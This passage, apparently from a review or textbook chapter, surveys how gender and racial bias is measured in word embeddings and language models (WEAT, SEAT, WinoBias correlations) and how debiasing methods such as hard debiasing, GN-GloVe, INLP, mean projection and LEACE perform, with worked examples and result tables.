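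Caliskan and colleagues suggested using WEAT to study groups that nobody can test any more, such as people in the past. In 2018, Nikhil Garg, Londa Schiebinger, Dan Jurafsky and James Zou used word vectors to trace a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes. Language models have replaced word2vec in practical systems, but that doesn't matter here because these studies are about the text. The main difficulty is knowing whose attitudes the text reflects. As the 2016 draft notes, the web isn't a representative sample of any population, and its word associations may be disproportionately American.

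A correlation of 0.90 with employment figures also makes the word "bias" ambiguous. The vectors for *nurse* and *engineer* reflect a fact about who does these jobs, and the same fact could lead a hiring program to treat an applicant unfairly. The correlation doesn't show whether a program would do so, which has to be tested on an actual program.

### From vectors to systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran such tests with hundreds of trained models. They used vectors from word2vec and from fastText, a related method that builds the vector for *childish* partly from pieces such as *child* and *ish*. They made many versions of each, varying the bias in two ways. Before training, they removed from the text either some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or some that went against the stereotype. After training, they used an algorithm that moves the vectors of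 some chosen pairs of words closer together and those of other pairs further apart. They measured WEAT for each version, trained a system that used the vectors without changing them, and measured the system's bias.

One of the tasks was coreference resolution, working out whom a word like *he* refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the same sentence with *she*. A biased system makes more mistakes when the pronoun goes against the stereotype. The other task was detecting hate speech on Twitter. Bias was measured by comparing the system's precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech) and recall (the share of hate speech that the system flags) on tweets that targeted different groups.

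If WEAT were a good forecast, systems should have become more biased whenever it rose. The results were a patchwork:

| Task | Correlation with WEAT |
|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec | moderate and positive |
| English coreference, fastText | none |
| English hate speech against women and men | none overall; for recall, positive or negative depending on how the bias was altered |
| Spanish hate speech against women | none positive, some negative |
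| Spanish hate speech against migrants | positive in one narrow setting, probably noise |

The choice of vectors could reverse the direction of the bias. With unaltered fastText vectors, precision in English was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

### Measuring the same bias on both sides

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two measurements had often concerned different biases. One of the WEAT tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant's group used measures whether word vectors associate men with mathematics and women with the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations such as physician and secretary, so a set of vectors could have one stereotype without the other.

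They therefore took the words for WEAT from each task's data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations, along with *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. For hate speech, they used PMI to find words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group, then selected from them by hand. They created 45 versions of the vectors with different levels of bias. With the matched words, the correlation between WEAT and bias on WinoBias was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard WEAT lists.

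This is a strong reply, but the matched and unmatched experiments differed in another way. In the matched one, Katô and Miyao used the WinoBias words and their neighbours both to alter the vectors and to measure them. In the unmatched one, they altered the vectors with words from the standard lists. The high correlation shows that moving *secretary* towards *she* changes how a coreference system treats secretaries. It is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank vectors not altered in this way. Katô and Miyao also warn against substituting WEAT for WinoBias, because some bias remained in the coreference system even when WEAT was zero.

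For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped. The correlations for gender were between −0.14 and 0.33, and those for race, which compared tweets in white-sounding and African American-sounding English, were between −0.23 and 0.24. One possible reason is that a hate-speech detector has to judge a whole message, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful. A coreference system has to link an occupation to a pronoun, which is closer to what WEAT measures. If so, WEAT can predict behaviour only in tasks that consist largely of matching words.

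### Association tests for sentences

A contextual model has no single vector for *nurse*, so researchers had to decide what to test. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each word into sentences with little content of their own, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", and applied WEAT to the vectors of the sentences. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). Here are three of their tests, with the average of a sentence's GloVe vectors for comparison:

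| Sentence test | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The newer models look much less biased, but they also score lower on flowers and insects. When May and colleagues gave ELMo, GPT and BERT single words instead of sentences, the models showed no significant preference for flowers. Since the test has trouble detecting this association, its failure to detect a racial one isn't reliable evidence that the models have none.

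Other results were erratic. The stereotypes that link men to mathematics and to science, rather than to the arts, are closely related, so their p-values should be similar. For BERT they were 0.00001 and 0.14, and for GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can reveal bias but can't show that a model is free of it, and that cosine similarity may be the wrong measure for such models. The doubt about cosine similarity fits Ethayarajh's finding, from the same year, that any two words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine close to 1.

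SEAT results are even harder to interpret for debiased models. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT showed no significant bias in four of six tests on a version of BERT debiased with an earlier method. The paper takes this as a sign that SEAT doesn't work for BERT. The debiasing could also have worked, and SEAT results alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

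The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan published in 2021, takes a word's vectors from many real contexts rather than artificial sentences and produces a distribution of effect sizes instead of a single one. This accounts for variation between contexts, but the test still relies on word lists and does not establish whether its scores predict anything.

Cao and colleagues examined that question in 2022 with 19 language models. Like Katô and Miyao after them, they took words for the intrinsic test from the data for the extrinsic one. For example, they used toxic words from a collection of online comments in CEAT. *Bias after Prompting* describes the outcome as a lack of transfer from the model to the task, caused by mismatched measures and noisy data, while Katô and Miyao cite it as evidence that matching the two tests matters. Both descriptions can be true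 if matching strengthened some correlations without making them reliable. None of the 19 models had been debiased, so they may not have differed enough in bias to show a clear correlation.

Other studies of language models from this period had conflicting results. According to *Bias after Prompting*, Delobelle and colleagues found no significant correlation in 2022 and noted that the choice of templates and words affected the outcome. Jin and colleagues had found in 2021 that biases do carry over to later tasks, and that reducing them in the model can make the tasks fairer. Most of this work concerned models like BERT, which developers adapt to a task by training them further. A weak correlation might therefore mean that the original bias was harmless or that the extra training had overwritten it.

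### What carries over when people use prompts

*Bias after Prompting* removes this complication by studying models adapted with instructions alone, which leave the model itself unchanged. It tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models on the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias and measured how much more often a model picks each occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female. The "intrinsic" version of this measure uses the occupation that the model rates as the more likely continuation of a text. The "extrinsic" version uses the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, with or without solved examples.

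Across 40 occupations, the two versions correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a separate set of questions about other groups, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

This is good evidence that a model's leanings persist across different ways of asking, but it does little to support the geometric measures. Both measurements being compared are based on the model's choices between words, and neither uses a cosine or a gender direction. The correlation also doesn't show whether vectors with more bias lead to systems with more bias, which is what Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked. A high correlation across occupations means only that the same occupations lean the same way in both measurements, and it would be perfect even if every leaning had shrunk by half. Something similar happened in Llama 3 70B, where the average bias fell from 22% in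 the intrinsic version to 10% with a plain multiple-choice prompt.

The link can also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers began the prompt for Llama 3 8B with statements that reversed the usual stereotypes about the two occupations, the correlation went from 0.98 to −0.62. The same kind of statements had little effect on Falcon 40B, where the correlation remained at 0.87. A forecast based on a model's biases therefore holds for prompts similar to those researchers have tested, but may not hold for others.

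Bai and colleagues adapted the idea behind WEAT from vectors to prompts. In their Word Association Test, a language model receives a list of words and assigns each one to one of two groups. The score adds the shares of words that follow the stereotype in two categories and subtracts 1. If a model assigns 80% of career words to a man's name and 90% of family words to a woman's, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, while random labels would give about 0. Models that showed little bias when asked directly showed systematic stereotypes on this test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the test to compare models with and without a reasoning step before the answer, and reports that reasoning lowers the bias in some cases.

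The new test doesn't have the problems with cosines, but it still measures associations between words. Abdullah X's 2026 study of surnames and applicant scores suggests that the gap between associations and decisions remains.

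## Removing the gender direction, and the bias that remained

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender bias in word vectors mainly to remove it. Their method, hard debiasing, became the best-known form of projection debiasing, and three years later Gonen and Goldberg made it the main target of their criticism.

### Hard debiasing step by step

The method has four steps:

1. Find the gender direction g from the ten pairs such as *she* and *he*.
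2. Decide which words are neutral. *Waitress* ought to keep its gender, so the method needs a list of exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions. A classifier trained on these then searched the full vocabulary of three million words and phrases, which brought the list to 6,449. Every other word counts as neutral.
3. Neutralise. Subtract from each neutral word its component along g, and rescale the result to length 1.
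4. Equalise. Adjust pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that their two vectors differ only along g.

The last step deals with a problem that neutralising leaves behind. *Babysit* may be closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather* even if *babysit* has no gender component, because the two grandparents also differ in other ways. Suppose the first of two numbers is the component along g:

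grandmother = (−0.28, 0.96), grandfather = (0.60, 0.80), babysit = (0, 1)

*Babysit* has a cosine of 0.96 with *grandmother* and 0.80 with *grandfather*. Equalising replaces the second number of both grandparents with the average, 0.88, and gives them opposite first numbers that bring their length back to 1:

grandmother = (−0.47, 0.88), grandfather = (0.47, 0.88)

After equalising, *babysit* has a cosine of 0.88 with both *grandmother* and *grandfather*, and any other neutral word would also have equal cosines with the two. But equalising also deletes differences that a program might need. For instance, one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it.

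To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 new pairs to match *she* and *he*, and crowd workers judged them as before. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Given "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?", the program now returned *physician* instead of *nurse*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed. A milder version, which balances removing gender against preserving the dot products between words, removed less of the bias.

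The choice of neutral words was a weak point. Ethayarajh and colleagues found *wolf cub* and *au lait* on the list of gender-specific words, while *godfather* was missing. They tested the list on vectors trained on Wikipedia, using analogies with a strong gender component. Hard debiasing preserved only 16.5% of the appropriate analogies but 80.0% of the biased ones, the opposite of what it should do. They then kept the projection but debiased a word only if it extended further along a direction made from stereotyped pairs, such as *doctor* and *midwife*, than along one made from pairs such as *man* and *woman*. This rule preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones.

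Other researchers also found that the method removes too much. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) tested harmless analogies such as "*boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*" on vectors trained on news. The error rate was 9.3% with the original vectors and 27.1% with the best hard-debiased ones. *OSCaR* (2020) argues that projection also weakens the link between *pregnant* and *mother*, which should be kept.

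### Gathering gender in one coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, changed the training instead of correcting finished vectors. Their method, GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), reserves the last coordinate of each vector for gender, so that a developer can delete it later. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

J = J(GloVe) + 0.8 J(separate) + 0.8 J(neutral)

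J(GloVe) is the usual GloVe objective. J(separate) decreases as words that are male by definition, such as *waiter*, move away from words that are female by definition, such as *waitress*, in the last coordinate. J(neutral) is computed from the other coordinates. It is the sum of the squared dot products between the neutral words' vectors and the average offset between male and female words, so it increases when a neutral word such as *doctor* or *nurse* leans toward either gender.

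Zhao and colleagues compared three sets of vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text. In one test, the program had to pick which of four word pairs best matched *he* and *she*: one that differs in gender by definition (*waiter*, *waitress*), one based on a stereotype (*doctor*, *nurse*) and two unrelated to gender, such as *dog* and *cat*. They also trained a coreference system with each set and measured how much better it did on stereotypical WinoBias sentences than on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender reversed.

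| | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gender component of occupations | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Picks the pair that differs by definition | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| The same, for pairs not used in training | 57.5% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Gap on WinoBias, in points | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 |

Deleting the gender coordinate reduced GN-GloVe's gap further, to 16.1 points. So both methods cut the bias of a working system roughly in half, and its score on an ordinary coreference test fell by less than one point.

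### What Gonen and Goldberg found

Gonen and Goldberg ran several tests on the two groups' published hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe vectors to see whether the old bias remained elsewhere in them. They left out words that are gendered by definition and gave each remaining word a bias score, its component along *he* − *she* in the original vectors.

In the first test, a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divided 1,000 word vectors into two groups by closeness alone. The vectors were those of the 500 words with the strongest female scores and the 500 with the strongest male scores. A random division would match the old scores about 50% of the time.

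Gonen and Goldberg next examined each word's neighbours. After debiasing, *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it may still be close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. For each word, they calculated what share of its nearest neighbours had leaned male before debiasing, and compared this with the word's own original bias score. They did this for the whole vocabulary and again for occupations.

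They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the old leaning of the other 4,000. It was a support vector machine of a kind that can draw curved boundaries. Here are the results, with ordinary GloVe vectors as the "before" for GN-GloVe:

| | Hard debiasing, before | after | GN-GloVe, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the old bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
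| Neighbours and old bias, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier recovers the old bias | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Finally, they repeated three of the WEAT tests. Debiasing works well on words such as *girl* and *brother*, so they used first names such as *Amy* and *John* to represent women and men. In the hard-debiased vectors, the p-values for the names' associations were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and the arts, and 0.0467 for science and the arts. For GN-GloVe, all three were below 0.01. These p-values show that the associations persisted, but they don't measure how much weaker the associations had become.

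Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, report effect sizes before and after a similar projection of word2vec. On the career and family test, which uses names, the effect size fell only from 1.62 to 1.33. On the mathematics and arts test, which uses words like *he* and *she*, it went from 1.00 to −0.54. The projection therefore reversed the association with explicitly gendered words but left most of the association with names.

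The clustering result also holds in Dutch, though not for every set of vectors. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that in two of three sets, the clusters matched the original bias almost perfectly, both before and after hard debiasing. In the third, from fastText, the match was only 61% even before debiasing, so there was little for the test to detect.

### Why the clusters survive

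A word's gender component is only a small part of its vector. Suppose each occupation has three coordinates. The first is gender, the second runs from work with people to work with machines, and the third stands for the length of training:

| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.3, −0.8, 0.5) | (0, −0.8, 0.5) |
| receptionist | (−0.3, −0.9, 0.3) | (0, −0.9, 0.3) |
| engineer | (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) | (0, 0.8, 0.5) |
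| mechanic | (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) | (0, 0.9, 0.3) |

Before the projection, *nurse* has a cosine of 0.97 with *receptionist*, −0.49 with *engineer* and −0.67 with *mechanic*. Afterwards the cosines are 0.97, −0.44 and −0.64. *Nurse* and *receptionist* still form one cluster, and *engineer* and *mechanic* the other. A classifier trained on only *nurse* and *engineer*, with their old labels, can use the second coordinate to label the other two correctly.

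The effect on real vectors is usually even smaller. In word2vec, the average size of an occupation's gender component was 0.08. For two occupations of that size, gender contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their cosine, so removing it barely changes which words are neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg's key observation is that most pairs of words stay as similar as they were, "almost by definition".

### Is recoverable information bias?

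One could object that the example's second coordinate is about people and machines, and that there is nothing sexist about placing *nurse* near *receptionist* because both jobs involve dealing with people. The old labels can be recovered only because women more often work with people and men with machines.

The words that Gonen and Goldberg used strengthen this objection. In the word2vec vectors, the five words with the strongest female scores were *petite*, *mums*, *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *sassy*, and the five with the strongest male scores were *rookie*, *burly*, *hero*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. Several of the male words come from sports reporting. An algorithm that separated sport from clothes and childcare would do well on the clustering test, and debiasing should not be expected to remove that difference in topic. The test also uses only the most extreme words, about 4% of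 the vocabulary, which are probably the easiest to separate.

A less serious objection is that the labels come from the same kind of score that the debiasing targeted. The hard-debiased vectors contain almost nothing along the old direction, so a classifier that is right 88.9% of the time must be using information from other directions. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took their labels from a direction based on a separate list of 23 family pairs and still found much the same clusters after hard debiasing.

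*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) points out that nobody has said how far apart stereotyped words should be in an unbiased set of vectors, since one can partly guess a word's stereotype from its legitimate meaning. The paper proposes looking for specific stereotypes instead. For example, *handsome* and *engineer* both describe men more often than women. Text that follows both patterns will contain "he is a handsome engineer" more often than any version with *she* or *sentimental*, so *handsome* moves closer to *engineer*, although there is no stereotype that engineers are good-looking.

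To measure such links, George and colleagues ran WEAT on stereotypically masculine and feminine adjectives and on occupations held mostly by men or mostly by women. The median effect size in ordinary GloVe vectors was 1.14. Their own remedy corrects the co-occurrence counts before training. If a text mentions twice as many male engineers as female ones, and each man is three times as likely as each woman to be called handsome, then *handsome* would occur near *engineer* 6/7 as often with equal numbers of men and women, so the program multiplies the count by 6/7. The correction lowered the median effect size to 0.81, and it had less effect when the test used mathematics and science instead of occupations.

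The test by George and colleagues is closer to what people mean by a stereotype, but the words' meanings still affect the result. The feminine adjectives include *sympathetic* and the feminine occupations include *therapist*, which would go together even without gender stereotypes. The researchers also didn't test hard debiasing, so their results don't show how much of this kind of bias it leaves.

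One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' goals in 2016 was to reduce indirect bias, such as the link between *receptionist* and *softball*. But they warned that *mathematician* and *geometry*, which both lean male, are similar for good reasons. After hard debiasing, *infielder* and *major leaguer* replaced *receptionist* and *waitress* among the occupations closest to *softball*, although *bookkeeper* was still in the top five. They admitted that they couldn't properly evaluate this improvement, because nobody knows how much of each similarity is due to gender.

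Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge the earlier discussion in a footnote, but object that it treats indirect bias "mostly as a nuance" and never measures how widespread the bias is before and after debiasing. This objection seems fair, because once two words' components along g are zero, the 2016 measure of indirect bias is also zero, even if bias remains.

To argue that the remaining associations are bias, Gonen and Goldberg point to their résumé classifier, which could extend a preference for some male-leaning words to others it has never seen. If *softball* lowers an applicant's chances because of the women in the training data, the harm is the same whether *softball* is close to *receptionist* because of gender or for another reason, such as topic.

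This is a good reason not to trust debiased vectors, but it doesn't show that every cluster is a bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, including Gonen, write that removing all indirect associations isn't necessarily the goal. *Engineer* and *car* may both be associated with men, but the link between them probably has little to do with gender. Whether a system uses the remaining information is a separate question.

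### A test on biographies

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, ran an experiment close to the résumé example. Using 397,340 online biographies, they trained neural networks to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They measured bias as the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the network classified correctly in each occupation, averaged over all occupations. They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 54% of the time.

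| Version | Accuracy | Gap between women and men | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the network less fair, probably because it leaves *he*, *she* and other gendered words unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components usually act as noise that obscures the signal from the pronouns. Hard debiasing removes this noise, so the network can detect a person's gender more easily.

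Strong debiasing, the version that worked best, removes the gender direction from every word's vector, including those of *he* and *she*, and gives both words in each gendered pair the same vector. Both steps are necessary. Removing the direction without equalising the pairs gave a gap of 10.3 points, still worse than no debiasing, and equalising the pairs without removing the direction gave a gap of 8.0 points.

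The damage from hard debiasing came from explicitly gendered words, a different danger from the one Gonen and Goldberg had warned about. The results of strong debiasing are more relevant to their warning. After it reduced *he* and *she* to the same vector, about three quarters of the original gap remained, and a classifier could still identify the person's gender 66% of the time. Some of this probably comes from implicit cues like those in the résumé example, though the list of gendered pairs may also have been incomplete.

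By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that hard debiasing cut the WinoBias gap in coreference from 30.2 points to 15.7. As with WEAT, the difference may come from the task. A coreference system links an occupation directly to *he* or *she*, while an occupation classifier can draw on a whole biography. "Lipstick on a pig" is therefore too harsh a verdict on projection for tasks like coreference, where it removed a good part of a real bias.

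### Removing more directions

Perhaps one direction is just too few. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection does exactly what it should under certain conditions. They call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair such as *man* and *woman* if its entries for the two in the co-occurrence table are equal. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, this means that

w · (c(man) − c(woman)) = 0

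where c stands for a word's neighbour vector. Under the conditions of the proof, neighbour vectors are a fixed multiple of the ordinary word vectors, so the equation holds whenever w is perpendicular to the offset *man* − *woman*. Projecting out the offsets of all the listed pairs makes every other word perpendicular to them. The result is the same as if the vectors had come from a text in which each of these words is equally associated with both members of every pair.

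Hard debiasing doesn't meet these conditions. It first rescales the vectors to length 1, which discards information about the table. It then removes only the first principal component of the ten offsets, whereas the proof requires removing every direction they span. The guarantee also covers only the listed pairs. A word that is neutral between *man* and *woman* may still lean towards *policeman* or *policewoman*, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why words still cluster by gender.

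It can't be the whole explanation. In the three-coordinate example, suppose that every gendered pair in the language differs only in the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate then satisfies the theorem for all of them, yet *nurse* and *receptionist* still have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The theorem guarantees that *nurse* is equally associated with *man* and *woman*, but it doesn't limit how similar two neutral words can be.

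Vargas and Cotterell tested whether gender lies along a curve that no straight direction can capture. They replaced the principal components with several non-linear versions and found no consistent improvement. In their experiments, ordinary linear projection applied to all words reduced the accuracy of a classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's from 97.4% to 70.2% for word2vec and from 97.8% to 75.7% for GloVe. Gonen and Goldberg found a much smaller drop, so the amount of recoverable information depends a good deal on how the projection is done. But 70% is still far above chance, and the correlation between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.740 to 0.675 for word2vec.

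The tests can also give conflicting results. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) describes a method that removed the clusters k-means had found, but a non-linear classifier could still recover the old labels. A second method passed both tests but did poorly on the WEAT test for work and family.

Changing the text before training has had mixed success as well. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words and first names in a random half of the documents, using 2,500 pairs of names matched by how common and how strongly gendered they were. A measure of how cleanly word clusters separate by gender fell by 58% for vectors trained on news and by 39% for those trained on Wikipedia. A classifier could still recover the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words.

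A small study from June 2026 tried removing more and more directions. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, calculated the principal components of gendered pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation and the first five for nearly 80%. They then removed the first component, the first two, and so on, and tracked four quantities:

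- Direct bias, the average gender component of neutral words, fell to nearly zero with the first component and stayed there.
- WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, in a different pattern for each set of vectors.
- The average distance between a word's old and new positions grew with every component removed.
- Words kept fewer and fewer of their original nearest neighbours.

The fall in direct bias is unsurprising, because the method deletes what the score measures. The distance also had to grow, since each projection removes another part of the vector. The WEAT result is more informative, but Kresin and colleagues show it only as rescaled curves, so the size of the changes is hard to judge. If associations were concentrated in the few directions in which gendered pairs differ, WEAT should have dropped along with direct bias. Pairs such as *he* and *she* may be a poor guide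 to the remaining associations, because they are chosen to differ in little besides gender, whereas *nurse* and *engineer* differ in many ways that correlate with gender.

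## From debiasing to concept erasure

Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier to show that hard debiasing left gender information in the vectors. A year later, Ravfogel and colleagues turned that test into a goal they called guarding, which requires that no classifier of a chosen type do better than a constant guess. Whether information counts as removed therefore depends on which classifiers are considered and which vectors they are applied to.

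Ravfogel and colleagues settled for guarding against linear classifiers. One reason is that the last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier, so it can't use gender if the vectors that enter it are linearly guarded for gender. The vectors should also stay useful, since setting them all to zero would guard every property.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works like this on GloVe vectors:

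1. Label some words. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and used the component along *he* − *she* to pick the 7,500 that leaned most male, the 7,500 that leaned most female and 7,500 neutral ones.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. With two labels, the classifier amounts to a single direction w, and the sign of w · x (plus a constant) decides the label of a word with vector x.
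3. Subtract from every vector its component along w. Now w · x is zero for every word, so this classifier has nothing to go on. The vectors for which w · x is zero make up the classifier's nullspace, hence the name.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction as well, and continue until no new classifier beats guessing.
5. Combine all the projections into one matrix, which can then process any vector.

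Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. With two labels, n rounds therefore remove at most n dimensions.

Hard debiasing also starts from pairs like *he* and *she*, but it removes the direction they define. INLP uses that direction only to label words as male-leaning or female-leaning, then removes whatever predicts the labels. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after the removal of ten hand-picked directions, such as *woman* − *man* and *mary* − *john*.

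After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The k-means clusters no longer matched gender, as a score for the overlap between clusters and gender groups fell from 100% to 0.31%. The associations of first names with career, mathematics and science were no longer statistically significant, with p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761. But the neighbours had hardly changed. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and that of its neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

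The clusters and the neighbours respond differently. A flat boundary separates two k-means clusters, so dividing words this way is a form of linear classification, and linear guarding should defeat it. But the definition of linear guarding allows *chemist* to stay close to other scientific words that used to lean male. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the neighbour test would then still count *chemist* as male-biased, even if the words share only a connection to science.

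They then applied INLP to the task of predicting people's occupations from online biographies, which Prost and colleagues had used to test hard debiasing. They represented each of 393,423 biographies by its word counts, by the sum of its fastText vectors, or by a hidden state from BERT. The gap is the same measure as in Prost and colleagues' test, except that occupations with large differences weigh more:

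| | Word counts | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before INLP | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| Gap before, in points | 20.3 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Gap after, in points | 12.4 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

The gap fell by between 39% and 52%, although the biographies still contained words like *he* and *she*. With BERT, this took 300 rounds, which can remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions, so the loss of accuracy isn't surprising.

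Even when a classifier can't predict gender across a whole set of biographies, it may still be able to predict it among the nurses alone. In this experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

### One projection instead of 35

INLP's dozens of rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which removes a single direction, the difference between the average vector of the male-leaning words and that of the female-leaning words. These averages take every word into account, whereas the directions found by INLP's classifiers depend mostly on words near the boundary between the groups. If most words lie elsewhere, removing such a direction leaves much of the difference in place, so another round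 is needed.

On the same GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier for male-leaning and female-leaning words to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. After mean projection, the neural network recovered gender 81.6% of the time, slightly less often than after 35 rounds of INLP. Neighbours kept their bias to about the same extent, with a correlation of 0.745. Mean projection also did less damage, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, while INLP changed 43.

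INLP did seem to have two advantages. It raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and people's judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. It also lowered some WEAT scores further. These results could mean that the later rounds remove subtler traces of gender.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this idea by following one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. The similarity correlation rose to 0.478 on average, and the WEAT scores were also close to INLP's. Even 35 random projections, with no attempt to remove gender, raised the similarity correlation to 0.447. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to help by reducing the number of dimensions, which has nothing to do with gender. This is a problem for anyone who deletes a property to find out whether a system needs it, because any change in the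 system's behavior may come from whatever else was deleted.

### Why equal means are enough

Mean projection worked well in experiments, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues didn't prove that it always guards a property. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), showing that a property is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

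Their definition of guarding uses loss, the penalty for a wrong or overconfident prediction, instead of accuracy. A property is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if replacing several predictions with their average never increases the average penalty. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex.

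Suppose the groups have equal means. The average of a linear score over a group is the score of the group's mean vector, so the average score is the same in every group. Replacing each score with that average can't increase the loss, because the loss is convex. Every vector then has the same score, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. If the means differ, tilting a constant guess slightly in the direction of the difference lowers the usual training loss.

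Many changes to the vectors would make the means equal. LEACE is the smallest, and it has an explicit formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

- μ is the mean of all the vectors, so x − μ is the position of x relative to the centre.
- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and no coordinate correlates with any other. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, W is Σ^(−1/2).
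- P projects onto the directions that correlate with the property after whitening. With two groups there is only one, the whitened difference between their means.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The formula finds the part of x that correlates with the property, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. For two groups whose means differ by δ, it simplifies (if Σ has an inverse) to

r(x) = x − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] δ

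Like LEACE, mean projection moves each vector x along δ, but it sets the distance using only x's component along δ, whereas LEACE uses all of x's coordinates.

Here is a two-dimensional case from the paper, with two points in each group:

| Group | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
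| B | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

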